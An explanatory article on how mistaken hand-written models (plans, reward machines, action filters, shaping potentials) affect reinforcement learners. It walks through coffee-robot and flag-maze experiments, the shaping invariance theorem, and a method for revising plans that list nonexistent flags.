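# What goes wrong when a hand-written model that guides a reinforcement learner is mistaken

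## How a hand-written model guides a learner, and how it can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner, or agent, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical rewards. It usually starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. This is slow, and if reward comes only at the end of a long task, the learner may never receive any. People therefore often give the learner a hand-written model, which describes what they already know about the world or the task in symbols that a person can read. The model can be a plan, a list of subgoals, a safety rule or a scheme for handing out rewards.

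An accurate model saves the learner a lot of exploration. But people who write models forget things, or describe a building as it was last year, and the learner then trains on their mistakes. Most of the evidence about the effects of these mistakes comes from small simulated worlds and theorems, so it is more useful for understanding how they affect learning than for estimating how often systems in real use fail.

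### Learning from reward

A standard test world in this field is an office building where a robot must fetch coffee and bring it to an office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) lay it out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* as a 12-by-9 grid, with a few cells marked for coffee, mail, the office, four places named A to D, and decorations the robot should not walk into.

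At each step the robot is in a state $s$, here the cell where it stands, and takes an action $a$, a move up, down, left or right. The environment passes to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, the transition probability, and returns a reward $r$. (In this office a move always succeeds unless a wall is in the way, so every probability is 0 or 1.) A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, one run at the task:

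$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth move is worth about 0.73 at the start. If the robot takes twenty moves to reach the reward, it is worth about 0.14.

Some learners estimate values without modelling where moves lead. Q-learning, the textbook method, keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the return that follows each state and action, and after every move shifts that estimate a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')$. Other learners also build a model of the transitions from experience and use it to compute ahead. A learner with its own transition model can compare it with one written by a person. If the person wrote that a door opens, for example, the learner may have a record of forty tries in which it did not. A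 learner with only values has some low estimates, which can have many causes besides a mistake in the person's model.

### One errand in three notations

The oldest notation comes from robot planning. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver that represents the world as a set of logical statements and each action as a precondition, a list of statements to add and a list of statements to delete. Later planners mostly reduced the statements to plain facts, each true or false. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, give the definition in that form. A model has a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal, and an action $a$ turns a symbolic state $s$ into

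$$a(s) = (s \setminus \text{del}_a) \cup \text{add}_a$$

provided that all its preconditions are in $s$. Otherwise the result is undefined. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that contains the goal.

Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the coffee errand this way:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
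|---|---|---|---|
| get-coffee | none | have-coffee | none |
| deliver-coffee | have-coffee | delivered-coffee, at-office | have-coffee |

The goal is delivered-coffee, and the plan is get-coffee, then deliver-coffee. The plan leaves out walls and distances, so the learner has to work those out. Illanes and colleagues have it train one small policy for each subgoal, which is an intermediate condition on the way to the goal. The get-coffee policy stops when have-coffee becomes true, and the deliver-coffee policy stops when the robot is at the office.

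A plan describes what to do but not what reward the learner receives for doing it. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the reward machine, a finite-state machine that uses events to determine which reward the learner gets at each stage of a task. Its inputs are propositions, which are named events or facts, such as "coffee" or "office", that are true or false at a given moment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller treatment, in which the simple version has a finite set of machine states, a start state $u_0$, some terminal states, and two functions. Both functions take the current machine state and the propositions that are currently true. One returns the next machine state, and the other returns a numerical reward.

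Two working states are enough for the coffee errand. The machine stays in $u_0$ until the robot reaches the coffee, then moves to $u_1$. From $u_1$, reaching the office ends the episode with a reward of 1. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

The labelling function is the rule or detector that determines, from the robot's cells and moves, which propositions hold after each step. In the simulated office it is a lookup table from marked cells to names. On a real robot it might be a camera and a classifier. The sequence of propositions over one episode is called a trace. Parac and colleagues give a short example in which the robot starts next to the coffee, steps left onto it, steps back right, and goes down twice to reach the office. The trace is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and the last move earns 1. A robot that skipped the coffee and went straight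 down would make the same last move but earn 0. The reward therefore depends on history, so the policy has to take in the machine's state along with the cell.

Temporal logic can describe many of the same tasks with formulas about time. In plain words, the rule for the errand might be that at some moment the robot has coffee, at that moment or later it is at the office, and until then it never steps on a decoration. The rule has to include the order, because "at some moment coffee, and at some moment office" also holds for a robot that visits the office first and finishes beside the coffee machine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that software can translate variants of this logic into reward machines, so the choice between the two is largely a matter of convenience for errands like this one. Engineers often write such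 rules as implications, in which the robot must do its part only if the environment behaves in a stated way.

### Hint, definition or limit

How much damage a mistake does depends less on the notation than on where the designer connects the model to the learner.

The model can serve as a hint that supplements a reward from another source. The hint may consist of subgoals, rules that favour some actions, or a shaping reward, which is extra reward for apparent progress. One well-known form of shaping reward provably leaves the best policies unchanged. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hint for the coffee errand is two rules that earlier researchers had learned from small examples: go to the coffee if the robot has none, and go to the office if it has coffee, in both cases only if no decoration is in the way. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal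 Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a harder errand in which the robot must also bring mail, but similar rules there cover only the coffee half. The reward does not depend on the rules and stays at zero until the whole task is complete, so a robot that follows the rules exactly and arrives without the mail gets no reward.

The model can also define the reward. In the ordinary use of a reward machine, the number it outputs is the only reward the learner receives.

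The model can also limit what the learner may do. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every action has a precondition, a formula over propositions, that rules the action out when the current state does not satisfy it. Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, compare a filter of this kind applied only after training, one also applied during training, and a neural network that learns to imitate the rules. Their filters can also trigger an action, such as grasping, once its preconditions hold. Shields limit the learner too, by blocking or replacing actions that a model predicts would break a safety rule. According to Oswald and colleagues, if the rules are valid and the symbols match the states they name, a filter guarantees that no action the rules cover can fire illegally. They also require that a legal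 action always has the effect written in the model. The filter cannot check whether the person's knowledge meets these conditions.

Suppose the designer's model places the coffee machine at A, but the building manager has since moved it to C. Used as a hint, the model gives the robot a small bonus for reaching A, while the real reward comes only when someone in the office receives a full cup. The robot wastes trips to A. But if it happens to pass through C on its way to the office, it collects a reward that the model did not lead it towards, and its value estimates change.

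A reward machine built on the same belief moves to $u_1$ at A and then gives a reward of 1 at the office. The robot learns to walk from A to the office without coffee and earns 1 every time, so it appears from every number in the training log to have mastered the task.

In the extreme case, the belief might be a filter that lets the robot press the coffee button only at A. The filter blocks the press at C, where it would work. The reward still correctly measures delivered coffee, but it stays at zero whatever the robot does, because the robot can never press the button at C, the only experience that would show the belief to be false.

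Only the hint lets an independent reward contradict the model. A limit that is too strict leaves the reward independent but blocks the actions that would produce evidence against the model. A limit that is too loose is an exception. If the robot breaks a vase that the rule's author overlooked, the reward will show the loss, provided it penalizes broken vases. The reward is independent only of this particular model. Toro Icarte and colleagues remark that in reinforcement learning "someone must program those reward functions", so the reward can also be wrong.

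The same model can serve as a hint to the learner or as part of the task's definition, depending on how it is used. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, the learner receives rewards computed from the correct labels during training, while the robot has only an unreliable detector to estimate how far along the task it is. The detector is a hint there, but it would become part of the task's definition if the reward were computed from its output.

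A plan can also limit what a learner finds, because a learner that must carry out the steps in order can never find a policy that departs from them. Illanes and colleagues prove that, even when the model matches its environment, the best available policy never improves and may get worse as the designer moves from no plan, to free choice among the planner's actions, to a partly ordered plan, to a strict sequence. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with two coffee machines. A learner that trains "get coffee" as a separate skill heads for the nearer machine, even when using the farther one would make the whole trip shorter. Every statement in that model is true, so a disappointing result alone is weak evidence that a model is false.

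### What a false model gets wrong

In the example of the machine that has moved from A to C, the designer's model contains a false statement. Guan and colleagues give a household example, in which a user writes that a door stays open after the robot goes through, when in fact it shuts by itself. A learner that aims for "in the room, with the door open" is then pursuing a state it can never reach.

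A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In Guan and colleagues' example, the user is not a robotics expert and doesn't know that the robot has to recharge halfway through the job, so the model doesn't mention a battery. In the office example, the same omission produces a plan that is correct according to the model, but the robot runs out of power in the corridor with the coffee. This kind of omission is hard to find by checking the model line by line, because no line is false and the model has no term for battery charge.

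Other omissions become false statements because of a convention that dates from STRIPS. To avoid listing everything that an action leaves alone, such as the position of every box when the robot walks across a room, Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an action changes and assumed that the rest stays the same. Leaving a change out of a STRIPS model therefore amounts to asserting that it doesn't happen. In the office model above, for example, get-coffee deletes nothing, so if the robot starts in the office, the computed state afterwards still includes at-office, though the robot is now at the coffee machine. This is harmless for the delivery errand, since the next step takes the robot to the office anyway. But if the goal is "have coffee and be at the office", the planner will return the one-step plan get-coffee from the same start, which leaves the robot at the coffee machine with its coffee.

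The property that fails here is what Illanes and colleagues call consistency. A symbolic model is consistent with its environment if the best policy for every planning action always finishes, with exactly the facts that the model predicts. They call this definition non-trivial because it depends on how optimal policies behave in a possibly complicated world, and they assume consistency only in their theorems.

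The remaining kind of error is in the labelling function rather than the plan or the reward machine. For example, the designer correctly writes "coffee, then office", but the detector reports "coffee" at the tea urn, so the robot delivers tea even though every transition of the machine is correct. Li and colleagues use a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite and has to guess from its position. Such errors are hard to avoid outside simulations. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this problem first among its difficulties: the knowledge is about symbolic properties, but the learner has only raw numbers.

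Attaching a symbol to the wrong thing doesn't always hurt performance. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) introduces reasoning shortcuts, cases in which a system gets the right answers with its symbols attached to the wrong things. It reports that the shortcuts it considers in learning a single task only swap names and do not harm performance. Merging is worse than swapping, because if coffee and tea share one symbol, no rule written in those symbols can separate them. Swaps are also safe only while the reward doesn't depend on the labels. If the labels trigger the reward and a detector swaps "coffee" and "mail", a learner rewarded for bringing coffee to the office will learn to bring mail instead.

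How a mistake is classified depends partly on the notation. In STRIPS, the belief that the machine at A makes coffee is written as an effect of an action. A reward machine contains few statements about how the world works, so the same belief is in the labelling function, which attaches "coffee" to cell A, and does not appear in the reward machine's diagram.

### False beliefs and badly chosen goals

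All of these mistakes are about facts, but a designer can also get every fact right and still ask for the wrong thing. In the version of the office that Illanes and colleagues use, each ordinary move carries a penalty of 1 and stepping on a forbidden cell carries a penalty of 10. They warn that with penalties alone and a discount factor below 1, a learner may prefer a small penalty for ever to a large one now. Suppose that the only way to the office leads over a forbidden cell right next to the robot, with the office one step beyond. Going there gives a total penalty of $10 + 0.9 = 10.9$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, while pacing for ever gives $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. The robot therefore paces, even though the building is described correctly, because the penalties make pacing the better option and the designer wants it to reach the office.

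A rough way to tell a mistaken belief about the world from a badly chosen goal is to ask whether the designer would still accept the specification as a description of what she wants if she knew everything about the building. If she would, and the robot still fails, the mistake was a belief about the world, and experience can in principle correct it. If she would want to withdraw the specification, the goal was badly chosen, and the learner can find that out only from her, not by exploring the office.

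The test does not always give a clear answer. Suppose a reward machine for the coffee errand does not mention decorations, so the robot walks through a vase on its way to the office and still earns its full reward. The designer may not have known that there were vases, which would be a gap in her knowledge, or she may have known and forgotten to say that she minded, which would be a badly written goal. The machine and the robot's behaviour are the same in both cases.

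People nearly always write goals in terms of something a detector can pick up. "Deliver coffee" becomes "visit the coffee cell, then the office cell", which is a sound translation as long as the machine is full and the robot doesn't drop the cup. The designer's definition of success now includes her belief about coffee machines. If the machine runs empty, we can reasonably describe her mistake as a false belief (she thought a visit to the cell meant coffee) or as a bad goal (she rewarded visits when she wanted coffee). Either way, the learner treats the visits as its goal and keeps earning reward for delivering an empty cup.

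## A maze learner given faulty plans

A mistaken hand-written model should do the least harm when it only gives the learner hints, because the real reward doesn't depend on them. Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of mistaken hints in a simulated maze. They turned a plan into a shaping reward, introduced four different errors, and recorded how each affected two kinds of learner.

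### The maze and the plan

Walls divide a grid of 13 by 18 squares into five rooms and two halls. The robot starts in hall A, can step to any of the eight neighbouring squares, and collects a flag by visiting its square. Rooms A, B, C and D hold one flag each, named after the room, and room E holds flags E and F. The episode ends when the robot reaches a goal square in room D. The robot receives a reward only at that point, proportional to the number of flags it carries. Room D opens off the hall where the robot starts, so a learner can easily settle for a short trip that collects a single flag.

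The designer's knowledge covers only which areas have doors between them and which area holds each flag. A mapping turns each detailed state into an abstract one by keeping the area and the set of collected flags and dropping the exact square. Seven areas and 64 possible sets of flags make 448 abstract states. With two STRIPS actions, MOVE and TAKE, a planner then computes a plan of 16 steps:

| Part of the plan | Step numbers |
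|---|---|
| Go to hall B, go to room C, take flag C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Go to room E, take flag E, take flag F | 4, 5, 6 |
| Go back through room C and hall B to room B, take flag B | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Go through hall B to room A, take flag A | 11, 12, 13 |
| Go through hall A to room D, take flag D | 14, 15, 16 |

A potential, written $\Phi(s)$, is a number given to each state. Here it is the number of the plan step that produces the state. Room C, for example, has potential 2 when the robot first enters, 3 once it has flag C, and 7 when it returns with flags C, E and F.

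### Why a wrong potential leaves the best policy alone

Grześ and Kudenko took the formula for the shaping reward from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The maze experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, so the robot earns $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$ for its first step into hall B. It earns $0.99 \times 7 - 6 = 0.93$ for going from room E with its flags (potential 6) back to room C (potential 7). It loses 0.06 for a move that stays inside room E at potential 6.

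Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are best, whatever numbers the designer chooses as potentials. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode. The first move contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The discount multiplies the second move's contribution by $\gamma$, which makes it $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens at every later state, so over an episode of $N$ moves the sum collapses like a telescope:

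$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(r_i + F(s_i,s_{i+1})\big) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i r_i \;+\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the robot starts, so the robot's actions don't affect it. If the last potential, $\Phi(s_N)$, is zero, every policy's return from that start shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of the policies doesn't change. This holds even if the plan is completely false.

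The condition on the last potential is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two ways to end an episode. One brings no reward but has potential 1000, and the other brings a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The shaped rewards for the final move are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the ending with no reward has the larger shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ therefore requires a potential of zero in every state where an episode stops, even if it stops only because the experimenter cuts it off after a fixed number of moves.

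The 2008 experiments predate this analysis, and Grześ and Kudenko's rule for potentials applies to the goal square as well. A robot that followed the whole plan would end at potential 16, while one that took only flag D would end at 0. The robot therefore gets a bonus for following the plan, which the theorem doesn't allow. The bonus was probably too small to matter much, since their graphs show returns in the hundreds.

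Designers who drop the subtracted term can get much worse results. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, it rode in circles, because part of every lap headed towards the goal. The potential-based form removes the gain from such loops. A robot that steps from potential 5 to potential 6 gains 0.94 and loses 1.05 when it steps back, so the round trip loses about 0.1 after discounting.

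Ng and colleagues traced several known faults of this kind to rewards without the potential-based form. They also showed that the form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment, since any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. The issue has returned with rewards written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards are not constrained to this form, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. If a learner can collect a bonus only once per milestone, it gains nothing by circling back for it, but the bonus can still change which route is best. A bonus at every step is worse because it can reward the learner for putting off finishing.

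### Four planted errors

SARSA, the simpler of the two learners in the maze, keeps only value estimates. After each move it shifts $q(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action it takes next. DynaQ also records where each move led and its reward, and uses these records to make extra, simulated updates between real moves. Both learners mostly choose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes choose at random, with a probability that fell from 0.3 in the first episode to 0.01 in the last.

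In ten runs without shaping, SARSA never learned to collect more than one flag. It quickly settled on taking flag D and walking to the goal. With shaping from the correct plan, it learned to collect all six in some runs. DynaQ needed less help, averaging 5.4 flags without shaping and collecting all six in every run with the correct plan. A faulty plan therefore deprives SARSA of help it badly needs, while DynaQ can do fairly well with no plan at all.

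**An unknown door.** Grześ and Kudenko added a door from room E to room B that the planner didn't know about, so the plan still took the longer route through room C and hall B. The error harmed neither learner. The first time the robot goes through the door with flags C, E and F, it jumps from potential 6 to potential 9 and receives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 9 - 6 = 2.91$. The crossings on the planned route give 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, and every extra move inside room C or hall B subtracts another 0.07 or 0.08. The shaping reward therefore favours the shortcut even though the plan leaves it out. An omission like this does little harm because the robot lands in a state that the plan already contains, only sooner than expected.

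For the opposite error, the planner's model included a door between rooms E and B that the maze didn't have. The plan was for the robot to go straight from room E, at potential 6, to room B, at potential 7. The only real way out was through room C while carrying three flags. That state isn't in the plan, so the outcome depends on the potential assigned to states outside the plan.

If they receive zero, the robot loses 6 by leaving, because $0.99 \times 0 - 6 = -6$. It would get this back on reaching room B, where the move from potential 0 to potential 7 earns 6.93, but it has to take the loss first. Grześ and Kudenko foresaw that a learner might never leave the room under this rule. They let off-plan states keep the potential of the last plan state the robot had visited. Leaving then costs $0.99 \times 6 - 6 = -0.06$, exactly as much as another move inside room E. (Since a robot can reach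 the same off-plan state from several points in the plan, the program stores the highest value so far, which stops the potential from changing continually.)

Even with this gentler rule, they call the effect of the missing door "destructive for SARSA". DynaQ found a solution close to the best one, and did better with the faulty plan than with no shaping or with a simple bonus for each flag. They don't explain the difference, but one reason may be that the potential stays flat at 6 from room E through room C and hall B, so every move there brings a penalty of 0.06, whether towards room B or away from it. The robot has to cross this stretch by chance before the shaping reward can guide it again, and by then SARSA may have learned to prefer a shorter trip with fewer flags. They also give no figure for the damage. The faulty plan may have done no more than take away the correct plan's help, since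 SARSA without shaping brought home only one flag.

**A flag missing from the goal.** When the planner's goal left out flag B, its plan covered only the other five flags. A learner could in principle find flag B by exploring, because leaving the plan carries no special penalty, but only DynaQ with shaping from the plan did better than the plan itself. Once the robot picks up flag B, every later abstract state includes that flag. No state in the plan does, so the robot gets no guidance towards the remaining flags for the rest of the episode. To learn that flag B is worth the detour, it must finish the trip without help and receive the larger reward at the end.

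**A poor order of flags.** For the last error, Grześ and Kudenko merged the two halls and gave the learner a plan that collected the flags in the order B, A, C, E, F, D, although another order was shorter. Every statement in the model was true, but most STRIPS planners accept any sequence that reaches the goal and ignore how far the robot must walk for each step. SARSA never improved on this plan, and DynaQ did so only when the potential was the sum of the plan step and the number of flags collected. The added count rewards the robot for collecting flags in any order, which presumably weakened the plan's influence.

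A missing door was harmless, but a missing flag stopped every SARSA learner from beating the plan, so the planted errors don't show that false statements are always worse than missing ones. The evidence is limited because it comes from one maze, and the outcomes with faulty plans are described only in words, apart from one graph for the unknown door.

### What the theorem leaves open

The invariance theorem holds for the plan with the imagined door as much as for a perfect plan. It covers how policies rank by their returns, but not how soon a learner will find the best one. To be sure of finding it, a learner like SARSA has to keep trying every action in every state, but in practice it explores less and less and stops after a limited number of episodes.

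This can be slow, as a rough calculation shows. With a 0.3 chance of a random action and eight directions to choose from, the robot has about a 0.04 chance of making any particular move it doesn't currently prefer. The chance of five such moves in a row is about 7 in 100 million. At the final exploration rate of 0.01, the chance of even one such move is about one in 800. Longer training would in principle correct a learner that has settled on the short trip to room D, but the experimenter may run out of time first.

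Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates include the potentials. Under most common ways of choosing actions, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. A plan with an imagined door therefore has the same effect as starting the learner with wrong value estimates for certain states. Experience can correct these estimates, but until it does, they influence where the learner goes and so what experience it gets.

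The learner's starting estimates can matter even if the potentials are perfect. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The best action then always has a shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. Q-learning converged quickly when all estimates started at 0, but didn't converge within 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1. If the estimates start too high, every untried action looks better than the tried ones, so the learner has to test them all. If they start too low, a mediocre action tried early looks better than the rest, so the learner keeps repeating it.

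One correction is to add a constant to every potential except those of states where an episode ends. The constant is chosen to match the starting estimates and the ordinary reward. This preserves the preferences between non-terminal states and can make learning much faster. But because terminal potentials are fixed at zero, it can also reward the learner for ending an episode without reaching the goal. In a grid with a penalty of 1 for every move, the corrected potentials were large negative numbers, so ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time, raised the potential to zero and brought a large positive shaping reward. Some runs converged very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out and never learned to reach the goal within the training budget.

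Potentials can also penalize progress if it comes in small enough steps. Müller and Kudenko show that with a positive potential, a gain of less than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ produces a negative shaping reward. The plan in the flag maze avoids this because its potential rises by a full point at every step. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a step from 100 to 101 would earn $0.99 \times 101 - 100 = -0.01$, so with a plan of several hundred steps, the same method would give the robot negative shaping rewards for following the plan.

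An incomplete hint can still help if the constant added to its potentials suits the task. Müller and Kudenko tested such a hint in Cart Pole, a standard task in which a learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The potential rewarded a vertical pole but ignored the requirement that the cart stay within a fixed stretch of track. When the added constant was zero or positive, the learner reliably reached a better policy faster than one without shaping. When the constant was negative, the learner barely kept the pole up. The hint ignored the track limit in both cases, so that omission can't explain the failure.

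Giving the learner more correct information doesn't always help either. Grześ and Kudenko also tried computing a potential for every abstract state, so that the potential rose along many routes to the goal. SARSA did worse with these potentials than with a plain count of flags. In one run it visited 202 abstract states, against 106 with the single plan. Grześ and Kudenko think it spread its early episodes over so many promising routes that it didn't learn the value of any long one before settling on the short trip. A plan's rigidity makes a nonexistent door very damaging, but if they are right, it also makes a correct plan useful to this kind of learner.

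The guarantee was also a poor guide to results in more recent experiments with no false facts planted in a plan. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on nine families of planning problems, with potentials taken from standard estimates of the distance to the goal. The network solved 41.6% of the problems with shaping and 40.4% with a reward only at the end, and its solutions with shaping were often much longer. Three runs of one learning method are too few to be conclusive, but the gain is small for hints computed from a correct model.

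*RECREG* (2026), which is mainly about keeping learners within safety rules, reports that in a gridworld, potentials derived automatically from a finite-state machine made its method less stable and led it to a worse policy. With the same potentials, a second algorithm collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that plans written by language models tended to stop short of the goal, and that shaping based on these incomplete plans was ineffective.

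### Why recording transitions helps

DynaQ did better with the imagined door because it uses each experience more than once. Suppose the robot wanders out of room E with three flags, crosses room C and hall B, and enters room B. SARSA updates its estimates once per move, so the value of room B reaches only the last few squares, and the robot has to repeat the walk many times before the estimates for room E change noticeably. DynaQ stores each move and can replay it, which carries the value of room B back to room E without another visit. Moves in this maze always have the same result, so one try is enough to record what a move does. If moves sometimes failed, the learner would need many more tries.

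The theorem is also more useful to a learner with its own model. Grześ shows this for R-max, an algorithm that computes the best policy for everything it has recorded and assumes that unfamiliar states are highly rewarding. R-max solves the shaped problem completely within the recorded part of the world, so the potentials cancel there through the telescoping sum. They can affect its behaviour only where it has too little experience. A wrong potential may still send R-max to explore unpromising places first, but its influence fades as the record grows. Grześ expects DynaQ to behave similarly, depending on how its model is initialised and how it performs simulated updates.

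Recording transitions did not overcome every error. DynaQ beat the plan without flag B under only one kind of shaping, and the badly ordered plan under only one other kind. It can replay only what the robot has already done, and a potential that steers the robot away from a useful detour makes that detour less likely to be recorded.

Neither learner corrected the plan. After enough bumps against the wall between rooms E and B, DynaQ would have learned that no move there led through, but the planner's list of doors and the potentials computed from it stayed the same. Grześ and Kudenko left repairing the plan from such experience to future work.

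## Finding false facts in a plan from repeated failures

To repair a plan, a learner must notice that its experience contradicts the plan, then work out which fact is wrong. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) presents a method for one kind of error, where the plan lists flags that don't exist.

The experiments used Grześ and Kudenko's maze with a few changes. The robot moves in four directions and, at the goal, receives a reward of 100 for each flag it carries. A scaling factor gives the last step of every plan the same potential, regardless of the plan's length, and states where an episode ends now have potential zero.

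### From a missed flag to a new plan

The program starts by listing the flags that the plan expects the robot to collect. It keeps a confidence value for each flag and recomputes it after every episode:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{failures}}$$

Successes are the episodes so far in which the robot picked up the flag, and failures are those in which it didn't. If the value drops below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking.

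The paper's example doesn't fit this formula. It gives a confidence of 1 to a flag that the robot collected in the only episode so far, where the formula would divide by zero. The example makes sense if confidence is the share of attempts that succeeded. A threshold of 0.3 on the ratio equals a threshold of $0.3/1.3$, or about 0.23, on the share, so the two definitions give different results only for flags that the robot finds in 23% to 30% of episodes. Under both, a flag that doesn't exist scores 0 after a single episode. The program waits for repeated failures only because a separate rule holds back all checks for the first few hundred episodes.

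After a flag is marked, the robot carries on learning until it happens to enter the room where the flag should be. It then starts a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, and tries every move from every square once. When it runs out of untried moves on a square, or steps out of the room, the simulator moves it back to the last square that still has some. Every move and every one of these jumps counts as a time step, so comparisons with other learners include the time spent searching. The robot doesn't update its value estimates during the search, because the search path gives no information about good behaviour.

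If the robot finds the flag, the program resets its confidence value and ordinary learning resumes. If the search fails, the program deletes the fact at the end of the episode and computes a new plan. Deleting the fact is enough because facts about other flags don't depend on it. If the model also contained a conclusion drawn from the deleted fact, such as "room C has more flags than room B", the program would have to delete that too.

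The potentials therefore change during training. Devlin and Kudenko had already proved that the invariance theorem still holds when potentials change, as long as the potential added to the robot's reward when it enters a state is also the one subtracted when it leaves.

### The missing flag C

In the paper's example, the maze contains only flag A, in room A, but the plan also lists a flag C in room C.

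| Step | Plan with flag C | Plan after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hall A | Hall A |
| 1 | Hall B | Room A |
| 2 | Room C | Room A, with flag A |
| 3 | Room C, with flag C | Hall A, with flag A |
| 4 | Hall B, with flag C | Room D, with flag A |
| 5 | Hall A, with flag C | |
| 6 | Room A, with flag C | |
| 7 | Room A, with flags C and A | |
| 8 | Hall A, with flags C and A | |
| 9 | Room D, with flags C and A | |

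Steps 3 to 9 require flag C, so the robot can never reach them. The highest potential it can get is at step 2, for standing in an empty room. Flag A is real, but the plan rewards taking it only at step 7, so the false fact about flag C also removes the guidance towards flag A.

After the first episode, flag C has a confidence of 0. (The example leaves out the delay of a few hundred episodes.) The next time the robot enters room C, it searches the room and finds nothing. The program deletes the flag, and the new plan leads straight to room A.

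### What revision gained

Efthymiadis and colleagues tested the method with SARSA, on plans with one, two and three false flags. They ran each setting ten times for 50,000 episodes and compared the revising learner with one that kept the false plan and one that had a correct plan from the start. The learner that kept the false plan stayed suboptimal throughout. The revising learner caught up with the one that had the correct plan after a few hundred episodes. Tests with up to eight false flags gave similar results.

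The graphs stop at 5,000 episodes because behaviour didn't change significantly after that. Despite the invariance theorem, the learner with the false plan did not recover even after another 45,000 episodes of practice. The flag C example also suggests why the number of false flags made little difference. The robot loses its guidance at the first false flag in the plan, so any later ones have no further effect.

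Efthymiadis's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), includes a learner without a plan, which the 2016 comparison lacks, and repeats each setting thirty times. That learner collected the least reward, so even a plan with false flags was better than no plan, presumably because its first steps were still reachable.

False knowledge helps less when none of the relevant facts are true. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) trained a learner to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, using potentials based on facts such as "the key opens the door". On a summary of its learning curve, the learner scored 0.66 with all three facts correct, 0.39 with no such facts, and between 0.36 and 0.42 when Syed replaced the relevant facts with wrong ones.

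### Why the robot searches before the program deletes

A record of failures looks the same whether a flag doesn't exist or the robot hasn't yet learned to reach it. In Grześ and Kudenko's maze, where the robot collected only one flag per trip with SARSA, a rule that relied on failure counts alone would have deleted the other five flags from the plan, although all five were real. Such a mistake would also tend to lead to more failures that seem to confirm it, since the new plan would no longer guide the robot towards the deleted flags.

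Nothing in the maze is random, so a complete search shows whether the flag is in the room. Efthymiadis points out that the program therefore can't delete a flag from the plan if it is really there.

Reaching this certainty takes many time steps. In a room of 6 by 6 squares, trying four moves from each square takes up to 144 steps, plus the jumps. The thesis calls exhaustive search impractical in large environments and suggests that designers may have to skip it there and risk deleting true facts. A physical robot also can't jump back to an earlier square, so it would have to look around with its sensors. If moves sometimes failed, even a complete search would leave some doubt.

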